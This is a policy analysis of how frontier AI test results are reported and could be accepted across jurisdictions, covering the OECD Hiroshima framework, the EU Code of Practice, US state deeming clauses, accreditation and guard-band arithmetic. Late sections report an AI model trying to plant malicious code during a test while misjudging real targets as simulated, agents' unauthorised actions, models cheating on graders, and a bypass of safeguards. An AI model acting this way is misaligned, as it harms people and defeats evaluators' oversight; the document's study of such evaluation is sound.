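The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has most of its testing questions in the first three sections. A company describes how it decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable, which may involve capability thresholds. It selects the kinds of tests it uses from a list that includes red teaming, public benchmarks and elicitation, and says whether any of the national institutes in the Network took part. It then explains who can approve a release and what evidence they need.

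Other questions cover the security of test environments and how the company shares results. None requires a score, a model version, a prompt or a confidence interval. Birch's developer could tick the box for outside red teaming and report that a national institute had helped, but a reader still wouldn't know which model the testers attacked, which dangers they looked for or what they found.

Version 2.0 may produce less detail about testing than version 1. In version 1, companies had to describe in their own words how they tested a model before it left development. They also said whether their public documents contained the "details and results" of safety evaluations. The corresponding boxes in version 2.0 refer only to summaries of results. Readers can now count more easily how many companies use a method, but may learn less about how each company uses it.

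Version 2.0 has one optional question where companies can estimate the staff time and annual expense of their compliance work, which could help with planning. If enough of them answered, the OECD could start to fill the gap in evidence on compliance costs, though the question doesn't separate testing from other tasks.

### Who has reported

By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports under the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine were Japanese and seven were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers had not submitted reports. Many kinds of organisation besides frontier developers can take part, and one report came from a South Korean preparatory school.

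When version 2.0 appeared, 57 organisations had promised to complete it. The OECD's list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI but not Anthropic or Google, which could still report. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September 2026. The OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

The new format already allows some simple comparisons. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations said they build or use AI agents. Of those, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections. These figures reflect what the organisations reported and don't measure how well the practices work.

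### What analysts found in the first reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The most detailed outside review is *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, from two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read 24 reports for it, surveyed 110 people in the AI community and interviewed some of those involved.

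The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with information on particular models, and one was mainly about specific models. This made them hard to compare. Many companies didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores.

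The largest developers could have given the most detail, but some relied heavily on links to their own policies and system cards. Links can be useful to an authority that wants the original documents, but they are a poor record because a company can later change the page, and readers could not then tell what it originally reported.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and also give money to Brookings, and one of the study's authors now works for Amazon. There is little sign that these ties softened the findings, which are fairly critical of large companies. Bogen and colleagues also saw benefits in the questionnaire, which helped companies find gaps in their own processes and agree internally on who was responsible for what. They recommended more numbers, clearer guidance and information on which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked.

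### Whether one report could serve many governments

The OECD (2026) says the framework provides comparable information and promotes interoperability between different countries' systems. Salesforce, one of the reporting companies, makes a similar case in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. If one report could satisfy several governments, developers would have much less paperwork.

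The best evidence for this comes from researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, who compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, they report that 80 percent of the questions cover topics also in the EU rules. Of those, 58 percent align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire.

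This overlap mainly helps a company that has already done its work for the EU. The researchers point out that such a company can use its European evidence to answer the OECD's questions. The reverse wouldn't work, because a general description of the company's red teaming would not give the AI Office the results for a particular model. In its guidance for the version 2.0 pilot, the OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete, while the EU's Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

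The OECD publishes companies' answers without checking whether they are true. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, companies declare that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check only that the company is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. A listing on the website is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD can remove a company that gave inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem.

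No testing law in the EU, the US states, China or South Korea appears to accept a Hiroshima report in place of its own filing. However, a false answer in a public Hiroshima report could still violate the three US states' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Although the framework is voluntary, it isn't open to companies from every country that supports it. Bogen and colleagues found that companies from 13 countries in the Hiroshima process's group of supporting governments could not submit reports at the start of 2026. Kenya was one of these countries, although it belongs to the Network.

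Governments could make more use of the framework without changing any law, for example by considering good reports when they buy AI products or award funding, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. An official abroad can also use a report to find a company's thresholds, policies and public test results in one place. The OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that companies would save money if countries standardised the evaluations themselves, even if only some countries made them compulsory. A shared questionnaire can't save companies that money unless the tests behind the answers also become more alike.

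### The three reports side by side

The developer of a model like Birch may have to write a model report for the AI Office and a transparency report for each US state, and can also choose to write a Hiroshima report. All three kinds of report cover how the developer assesses serious risks and whether outsiders took part in the testing. The developer can prepare them from one evidence file, but none can replace another.

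The EU report is the most useful for judging a particular model, but other authorities don't normally see it. A developer that wants a foreign authority to rely on its tests will have to offer that authority the underlying evidence directly.

| | Hiroshima report | EU model report | US state transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write it | Nobody | Signatories of the Code with a covered model | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds |
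| Subject | Mostly the company's general practices | One model | One new or substantially modified model |
| Test results | Not required, though companies can link to them | All results relevant to systemic risk | A summary |
| Prompts, settings and transcripts | Not required | The developer can supply them so that the AI Office can repeat a test | Not required |
| Outside testers | Whether the company uses them, and whether a Network institute took part | Their findings, and whether outside input affected the release | How far they took part |
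| Reasons for release | The company's general decision process | The reasons for releasing this model | Not required, though the developer reports the steps it took under its framework |
| When | Once a year | Before release, after material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | At release |
| Who can read it | The public | The AI Office | The public, with redactions |
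| Who checks it | OECD staff, for completeness only | The AI Office | State authorities can act on false statements, and Illinois adds an audit from 2028 |

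## Legal routes to having a result accepted elsewhere

A developer can send its evidence file to any authority willing to read it, but an authority usually needs a law or an agreement before it can accept a foreign result in place of its own requirement. Four routes could provide this legal basis.

| Route | What the second authority accepts | Where it exists in AI law | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
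| Deemed compliance | Compliance with another authority's rule | Three US state laws, for federal rules only | A clause in the second authority's law and a comparable rule elsewhere |
| Accreditation | The competence of the laboratory | No scheme for frontier tests, though California will register AI auditors | A validated test and someone able to check laboratories |
| Common standard | The test method | The EU AI Act, once a suitable standard exists | Agreement among experts and a law that gives the standard effect |
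| Treaty | Test data or certificates from the other country | The EU AI Act, for bodies that assess high-risk systems | Agreement between governments and trust in each other's inspectors |

By December 2026, none of these routes appeared to let an authority accept a foreign test of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities in place of its own.

### What the state laws accept from federal rules

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each contain a deeming clause. Once a state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead of the state one. The clauses differ in how much of the state law a developer can replace this way.

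| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agency have to designate a qualifying rule? | No | No | Yes |
| What must the federal rule contain? | Incident reporting at least roughly as strict as the state's | Same | Same, plus equivalent treatment of catastrophic risk and equivalent independent audits |
| What does following it satisfy? | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents, if the developer sends the state copies | The whole Act, as far as the developer meets the federal rule |
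| Does this reach tests? | No | No | Yes, indirectly |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the duties to have a framework, assess catastrophic risk and publish the results in a different section from incident reporting. A developer would still have these duties in California even if it complied with a demanding federal law on testing. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, has an even narrower clause, covering a single subdivision on incident reports.

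Suppose Congress required developers to report every serious incident within 24 hours and did nothing else. California and New York could designate that law, and the developer of Birch, the larger of the two invented models, could follow it in both states. Illinois could not designate it, because *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, also requires the federal rule to include audits.

If Congress added risk assessments and audits equivalent to those in Illinois, the Illinois agency would have to designate the law. Birch's developer could then run its tests under the federal rule, and they would count in Illinois because that rule would substitute for the state's framework duties. California would still expect a framework and published results.

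A guidance document can qualify too, so a federal agency could open the Californian route without an act of Congress. This is less likely to work in Illinois, because the document would have to require audits, and guidance normally isn't binding.

Developers have some reason to be cautious about using these clauses. Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that a developer violates Illinois law if it declares its intent to follow a federal standard and then fails to meet it. California and New York have the same rule. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* adds that the Illinois attorney general might therefore be able to enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce.

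None of the clauses mentions foreign law. California can't designate the EU's Code of Practice or New York's law. All three laws also make their duties cumulative with those under other laws, so a company that complies fully in Europe must still meet all of each state's requirements.

### OpenAI's proposal to California

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a much broader rule. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had announced it would sign the Code and already worked with CAISI, so it would have qualified on both grounds.

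Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code already created requirements similar to those under discussion in California. He also thought national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI (2025) warned in its public summary of the letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

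Critics replied that a company could sign the Code without complying with it. If a signatory broke its promises, the AI Office could act, but California would have given up its power to do so. The AI Office couldn't impose fines for such breaches until August 2026, a year after the letter. And because the Code applies to models offered in the EU, a developer might sign it and still release a different, less carefully tested model in California.

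*The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) distinguishes harmonization, in which each government keeps its power to enforce, from substitution, in which complying with one framework removes the need to comply with the other. OpenAI was asking for substitution. The critique also describes the Code as weaker than SB 53 on transparency, because much of the information goes to regulators rather than the public.

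The objections to the CAISI half of the proposal are stronger. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and its work focuses on national security. Its findings may be classified, and California couldn't enforce them. A developer could have satisfied the proposal by giving CAISI access to a model, regardless of what CAISI found.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered these points directly. Its argument about capacity has some force, and nomadsvagabonds concedes that California shouldn't run its own tests against classified biological threats. But the state can leave such tests to others and still require companies to publish their results, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 as enacted does this, and neither the Code nor a CAISI agreement counts as compliance under its deeming clause.

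The idea returned in February 2026 in SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under the bill, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code. It could also qualify through a federal agreement, provided the agreement allowed tests, such as assessments of cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about models already on the market. The release condition partly answered the objection that CAISI's findings might stay secret. The bill also accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

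In return, the bill would have given developers relief from paperwork and, more significantly, protection from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and that Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". SB 315, which Illinois enacted that July, does not limit existing rights and remedies.

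OpenAI then changed its position, and by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The head of an AI control company told Fortune (2026) that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb the cost of the expanded requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) supported all three state laws and called for mandatory federal rules based on capability. He wanted states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt, and governments to develop internationally compatible ways of measuring capabilities. The post did not repeat the request that California accept the Code or a CAISI agreement.

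Deeming could also work in the other direction, with the EU accepting compliance with SB 53. This would be risky for the EU, because an authority can safely accept compliance with a foreign rule only if the rule guarantees something about the tests. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 allows a large company to publish a framework in which it promises to do almost nothing about a risk. The law also gives the state no systematic way to check that companies keep their promises.

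### How a laboratory's results cross borders

Accreditation avoids this problem by focusing on the laboratory. Suppose a laboratory in Manchester measures lead in toys, and an importer in Japan wants to rely on its report. The report becomes acceptable abroad in several steps:

1. The laboratory applies to Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS. Assessors check it against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. They look at its impartiality, the competence of its staff, its records, and whether it has validated its methods and can estimate their uncertainty.
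2. UKAS accredits the laboratory for particular tests. Accreditation for measuring lead doesn't cover a test of whether the toy catches fire.
3. Assessors from accreditation bodies in other countries regularly evaluate UKAS itself.
4. Bodies that pass can sign the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). The signatories, in more than a hundred economies, treat results from one another's accredited laboratories as equally reliable.

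The arrangement binds accreditation bodies, not governments. A regulator has to decide that it will accept reports from accredited laboratories, and many do so by referring to the arrangement in their rules. (ILAC planned to merge with its sister organisation for certification bodies in January 2026, so newer documents may use a different name.)

Neither the EU's Code nor the Illinois audit rules require accreditation. An AI laboratory could seek it voluntarily and use it as evidence of competence, but would first need a test precise enough for an assessor to check. The standard also calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. An assessor would want an explanation for a gap as large as the one between South Korea's and Singapore's agent test results before accrediting either laboratory.

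Accreditation would suit automated tests better than the methods that matter most for dangerous capabilities, such as expert review. Two laboratories can run the same code on the same model and compare their scores, but it is much harder to show that two teams of experts would judge a plan for a biological weapon in the same way.

### California's system for AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and designate those that qualify. A California State Senate press release described the bill as a voluntary framework for independent assessments of AI systems and models. An early version would also have created a state commission and minimum safety standards, but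 legislators removed both in August.

AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. People will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor through the register's website, according to CalMatters.

Xinhua explains that under both laws, a covered audit examines a company's internal controls, processes or systems in order to comply with state law. An uplift trial that a British laboratory ran for the EU's Code would probably fall outside this definition. If a developer hired the same laboratory to check its compliance with SB 53, the laboratory might have to register. The California Legislature's *SB 813* lets nonprofits and academic institutions be auditors, and its definition of an auditor does not limit where they may be based.

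The software industry opposed both bills. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent two weeks before the signing, the Business Software Alliance called a state-specific system premature because methods of auditing AI are still developing. It complained that SB 813 did not require an organisation to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of its methods. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards only "to the extent practicable". The Alliance wanted California to build on international accreditation instead.

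It also doubted that audits would stay voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes it relevant that the developer had an audit to a standard identified under the law. Companies might then buy audits mainly to protect themselves in court.

The warning about fragmentation is reasonable, because an auditor that had to satisfy separate criteria in California, Illinois and the EU would spend time on applications that it could spend on testing. But the association's alternative depends on the same immature methods, since an international accreditation body also needs something definite to check. The association's members are companies that might face audits, and they didn't all agree. OpenAI, which the letter lists as a member, endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them.

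The agency still has to write the criteria, so it could accept foreign accreditation as evidence of competence. That would connect California to the ILAC system without a treaty or a new law.

### Testing bodies from outside the EU

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a testing body from a non-EU country to do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that checks certain products before they go on sale in the EU. That country must have an agreement with the EU, and the body must meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

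This route covers only some high-risk AI systems. Developers of many high-risk systems, including most recruitment tools, assess their own products. A notified body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside check.

Developers of general-purpose models, including Birch's developer, must satisfy the AI Office rather than a notified body. The Code lets them hire an external evaluator from any country. This route is easier for the evaluator than Article 39 because it requires no treaty or official approval. But the evaluator's report is only evidence for the AI Office to consider, whereas a notified body can issue a certificate with legal effect.

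### Common standards

The EU can give a common test method legal force through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Article 40 of the AI Act extends this presumption to general-purpose models. A harmonised standard could therefore give developers more legal certainty than the Code, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

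No harmonised standard for testing these models appears to exist yet. JTC 21, the responsible committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, has concentrated on high-risk systems and fallen behind schedule. The delay was one reason the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules to December 2027.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have a joint AI committee, SC 42, which has published more than 20 AI standards, according to the Business Software Alliance. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can be certified as following it, but a regulator can't tell from the certificate whether a particular model can help make a weapon. SC 42 is also developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with parts planned on red teaming and on systems that generate text from prompts.

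The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a standard for assessing foundation models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes the standard, Recommendation F.748.77, which the ITU approved in December 2025 and published in March 2026. The standard sets out the steps of an assessment, from analysing requirements and preparing data to running the test and perhaps publishing the outcome. The assessment covers qualities such as accuracy, reliability and security, and the assessment tools must produce consistent results and disclose their metrics.

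These are sensible requirements for comparing products, but they are too general for a trigger evaluation. Two laboratories could follow the recommendation and still use different tasks, amounts of elicitation and pass marks. ITU recommendations are also voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

China isn't a member of the Network but takes part in ISO, IEC and the ITU, so a standard from one of these bodies could spread a shared method further than the Network's guidance can. The European bodies can also adopt an ISO or IEC standard as their own instead of writing a different one.

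In the United States, standards can gain legal force through a developer's own framework. The three state laws require a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. If Birch's developer promised to follow a particular ISO method for its cyber tests, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise.

### Chemical safety data

The most successful precedent for sharing test results comes from chemical regulation. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must test whether the product causes cancer, harms fish or irritates the skin. In the 1970s, companies often had to repeat these studies for each country. Regulators had good reason to be suspicious of the studies, because investigators had found fabricated ones at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest testing firms in the United States.

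In 1981 the OECD adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, every other member must accept the data for its own assessment. The guidelines specify how to do each kind of study, in some cases down to the number of animals and the doses. The principles require the laboratory to name one person responsible for each study, keep the raw data and have its own quality staff check the work.

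Each government inspects its laboratories and audits some of their studies. Under rules that the OECD added in 1989, a regulator with doubts about a foreign study can ask the other country's inspectors to look into it. Teams from several countries also evaluate each national inspection programme. Countries outside the OECD can join if their programmes pass this evaluation, as India, Brazil and South Africa have done.

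Governments accept one another's data but make their own decisions. Germany could ban a pesticide and Japan could approve it based on the same studies. This is the fourth of the five degrees of reliance. It probably explains much of the system's appeal, since no country had to give up control over which chemicals it allows.

In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals programme, which centres on mutual acceptance, saved governments and companies about €309 million a year. The OECD runs the programme, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the system has lasted more than 40 years and avoids much repeated animal testing. The system's main limit is that it covers only studies with an agreed guideline, and each new guideline can take years to write.

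### Security certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The product's maker hires an approved laboratory to test one version of the product against a written list of security claims. A national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. The other members of a recognition arrangement, which began with a handful of countries in 1998 and now has about 30, recognise the certificate.

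Members can join in two ways. Some issue certificates, and other members regularly check how they do so. Others only accept certificates, which lets a country without its own laboratories benefit from the system. The arrangement is not legally binding, and a member can refuse to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its laws.

At first, members recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven "evaluation assurance levels". The levels describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Laboratories had wide discretion in applying these general levels to very different products, so it was hard to tell whether two certificates at the same level meant the same thing. Evaluations were also slow and expensive, and often involved more paperwork than testing.

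In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. They now recognise certificates above the second level only if the laboratory used a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests for one type of product that governments, companies and laboratories wrote together. Several European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves under a separate agreement between governments that knew one another's laboratories well.

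Frontier AI testing resembles the arrangement before 2014. Appendix 3 of the EU's Code specifies how rigorous a test should be, much as the assurance levels did, but developers choose the tasks. The closest equivalent of a protection profile would be a single agreed test with fixed tasks and rules for elicitation and scoring, such as a test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

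### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

Under the mutual recognition agreement that the EU and the United States signed in 1998, the two sides instead kept their own product rules, but each could designate laboratories or certification bodies to check products against the other's rules. For example, a European laboratory could test a radio against American requirements, and the maker wouldn't need to have it tested again in the United States. Under the same system for AI, an American evaluator could certify that Birch met the EU's testing rules.

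The agreement covered six sectors, with very uneven results:

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, recreational boats | The agreement came into operation |
| Electrical safety | The American workplace safety agency wouldn't accept laboratories that Europeans had designated, and the EU suspended this part |
| Medical devices | This part never became fully operational |
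| Inspections of medicine factories | The first attempt failed, and a revised version succeeded in 2019 |

Recognition of factory inspections took longer than planned. The original agreement gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) three years to decide whether European inspectorates were equivalent to its own, but that period ended in 2001 without full recognition.

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. The US and the EU revised their agreement in 2017 and made a separate commitment that let them exchange inspection reports containing trade secrets. The FDA then assessed the inspectorates country by country and had recognised every EU member by July 2019, 21 years after the original signing. Each side can still inspect facilities in the other's territory when it sees a need.

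### Which conditions AI testing meets

Authorities can already separate an AI test result from the decision they base on it, which is one of the conditions behind the success with chemicals. The EU and the American states also list enough of the same dangers to share some tests.

The most obvious missing condition is an agreed method for each kind of test. The Network's guidance covers how to plan and record an automated test, so it is closer to the OECD's laboratory principles than to the OECD's test guidelines. No two institutes have published evidence that they can independently run the same test of a dangerous capability and get matching results.

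No one inspects AI laboratories on behalf of foreign authorities either. The chemicals system relies on national inspectors whom other countries have evaluated, and many governments would have to build such a service for AI from very little. In a review of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. The review is not meant to be read as a ranking, but the general pattern suggests that few countries could soon vouch for a laboratory that tests frontier models.

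What is being tested is also less stable, since a developer can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon, while a pesticide's active ingredient stays the same for decades. The Common Criteria show that such changes need not rule out recognition, because each certificate applies to one version of a product. But an AI report might be outdated before a foreign authority finishes reviewing it.

The financial motive is weaker too. Mutual acceptance of chemical data saves money because companies test so many substances. Few developers make frontier models, so governments would have to set up inspections and negotiate guidelines for a small number of tests. Evaluators are scarce, so saving their time might be a better reason for mutual acceptance.

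Finally, the authorities need legal power to accept foreign results. The FDA's experience suggests that a signed agreement achieves little if the agency that must apply it lacks clear authority or confidence in its counterparts. States with AI laws face another obstacle, because the US Constitution bars them from making treaties. California's legislature could instead amend SB 53 so that its deeming clause covers tests and lets the state designate foreign rules as well as federal ones.

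## Deciding whether to accept a foreign result

An authority that has the legal power to accept foreign results still has to judge each one. Suppose a British laboratory finds that the invented model Birch can't give serious help with biological weapons, and the AI Office wants to rely on that finding. It could ask seven questions, in this order:

1. Did the laboratory test the same version of the model, with the same safeguards?
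2. Did it measure the danger that the AI Office's rules cover?
3. Did it try hard enough to bring out what the model can do?
4. Was the laboratory competent and independent?
5. Are the raw logs available?
6. Is the result recent enough?
7. Is the score far enough from the threshold?

An official can answer the first two questions from the opening pages of a good report, but the last takes some arithmetic. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the official usually doesn't need to ask the rest.

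### The same model and the same danger

Models with almost the same name can behave very differently. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of simulated runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent, according to eWeek. Anthropic warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour, but an authority that applied one version's figure to the other would still be badly misinformed.

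The authority also needs to check how a foreign test treated safeguards. Results from the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, tested without safeguards, are relevant to both products and to a security service that Anthropic builds on the same model, but a test of how often Fable refuses dangerous requests is valid only for Fable. The authority may therefore be able to accept one of these results from a foreign report and not the other.

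The second question is harder when two laws use similar words for different harms. CSIS points out that the EU considers some kinds of harm that the US state laws leave out, such as disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. An American evaluator could honestly conclude that Birch posed no catastrophic risk because the worst attack it managed would cut off a city's water for a day without seriously hurting anyone. The AI Office couldn't adopt that conclusion, but it could use the list of hacking tasks that Birch solved, and it should read that list before the conclusion.

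### Why a reassuring result needs more checking

If a laboratory shows that Birch can break into a well-defended network, the model has that ability regardless of who ran the test. But if the laboratory tries and fails, either Birch can't do it or the testers didn't try hard enough.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the AI Office starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Birch has a certain dangerous ability. If the ability exists, a skilled laboratory will find it 90 percent of the time and a weak one 50 percent of the time. If it doesn't exist, either laboratory will wrongly report it 2 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives the AI Office's new estimate:

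| Result | Chance that Birch has the ability, after a skilled laboratory's test | After a weak laboratory's test |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory finds the ability | 92% | 86% |
| The laboratory finds nothing | 2.5% | 11% |

A positive finding from the weak laboratory is almost as convincing as one from the skilled laboratory. After a negative finding, the remaining risk is more than four times as high if the weak laboratory did the testing. An authority can therefore act on positive findings from almost any competent source, but should accept negative ones only when it can judge the testers' effort.

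Positive findings can also be wrong, for example if the model cheated by accessing the answers or the grader was too lenient. These errors are usually easier to catch than those caused by attacks the testers never tried, because a successful attack leaves something to inspect and repeat.

A developer might also dismiss a worrying finding by arguing that the model thought it was in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real project during a test by UK AISI. They recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies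 behaved similarly.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A foreign authority should do the same, although it can't infer from the simulations how often the model would attack in ordinary use.

To assess a negative finding, the AI Office would compare the laboratory's work with Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice. It should also look at how the score changed as the testers put in more effort. If the score was still rising when they ran out of time, they hadn't found the model's limit.

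### The evaluator, the logs and the date

No accreditation scheme exists for frontier tests, so an authority has to assess an unfamiliar laboratory itself. One practical method is to give the laboratory a model the authority has already tested. If the laboratory misses an ability the authority knows the model has, its negative findings on other models deserve little trust.

An institute's independence depends on its access to models as well as its funding. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argues that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth". An institute that fears losing access has a reason to soften its reports. UK AISI seems not to have done so, since in August 2026 it published reports of unauthorised actions by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Still,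 a foreign authority should ask whether the developer could review or delay the report.

The authority can check the grading by reading a random sample of the logs. In the Network's pilot, faults in Singapore's set-up lowered its maths score by about 6 percentage points, so roughly 6 in every 100 answers were affected. A reader of 60 random transcripts would have had about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one of these. If 60 random transcripts contain no faults, the authority can be about 95 percent confident that the fault rate in the full set is below 5 percent. But the authority can't tell from the logs how the model would have answered a better prompt.

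Reassuring results also go out of date faster than worrying ones. An ability that testers have demonstrated remains as long as the model and its tools don't change, but a failure to find an ability becomes less convincing each time someone invents a better way to draw it out.

Findings about safeguards can quickly become out of date. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A favourable report from the week before would have missed this problem. Anthropic then added a safeguard that blocks the technique, so a report from the week after would soon have been out of date too.

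The EU's six-month cycle for the most capable models is a sensible maximum for how long an authority accepts a foreign result. The authority could end the acceptance early if the developer changes the model or someone publishes a new attack.

### How far below the threshold is far enough

Suppose a duty begins at a score of 85, and a laboratory reports 84. Another competent laboratory might have reported 86. People who measure things for a living deal with this problem by using a guard band, a margin next to the limit in which they won't accept a result. For a test in which a high score means danger, the rule is:

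Accept only if score + k × spread between laboratories < threshold

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores that different laboratories get for the same model. A more cautious authority uses a larger multiplier k. If laboratories' scores follow a bell curve, 5 percent of them fall more than 1.645 spreads below the average. With k = 1.645, a model whose average score was exactly at the threshold would wrongly pass about one time in twenty.

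The three institutes' scores on the pilot's reading test can serve as an example if we treat skilled reading as a dangerous capability. Singapore reported 77.5, the UK 73.3 and the US 82.7.

1. The average is about 77.8.
2. The scores differ from it by −0.3, −4.5 and +4.9.
3. The squares of these differences add up to about 44.3.
4. Dividing by two, one fewer than the number of laboratories, gives about 22.2. The square root is about 4.7.

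Suppose an authority with a threshold of 85 receives Singapore's score of 77.5, which is 7.5 points below the threshold. At k = 1, the calculation gives 77.5 + 4.7 = 82.2, so the authority accepts the result. At k = 1.645, it gives 77.5 + 7.7 = 85.2, which is above the threshold, so the authority has to ask for another test.

Three laboratories are too few to estimate the spread reliably. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30 points. The standard correction for such a small group would replace 1.645 with 2.92, which would raise Singapore's adjusted score to about 91.

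The institutes also used different prompts on purpose, so the 4.7 points mostly reflect the effect of the prompts. Laboratories that followed one method would probably differ less. With the same guard band, the British score would pass at 81.0 and the American one would fail at 90.4, even though all three institutes tested the same model. An authority that had all three scores should start from the highest rather than average them, because the low ones may reflect weaker elicitation.

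Agreement on methods narrows the guard band. On the pilot's maths test, the spread fell from about 3.4 points to 0.9 after the institutes fixed their faults. At k = 1.645, the guard band shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.4, so many more results near a threshold would become acceptable.

The separate agent tests by South Korea and Singapore show the opposite case. Their scores for the best model, 8.2 and 39.4 percent, have a standard deviation of about 22 points. Because a high score was good in that test, an authority would subtract the guard band, about 36 points, instead of adding it, and Singapore's 39.4 would count as about 3. Two results give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, but no authority could base a decision on a test whose results disagree this much.

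A guard band covers only the differences between laboratories. If they all used weak prompts, their scores would agree closely and the band would be narrow, but the model could be far more capable than any of them reported. The guard band is therefore the last check, and it can't make up for a failure on elicitation.

### Accepting a result or repeating the test

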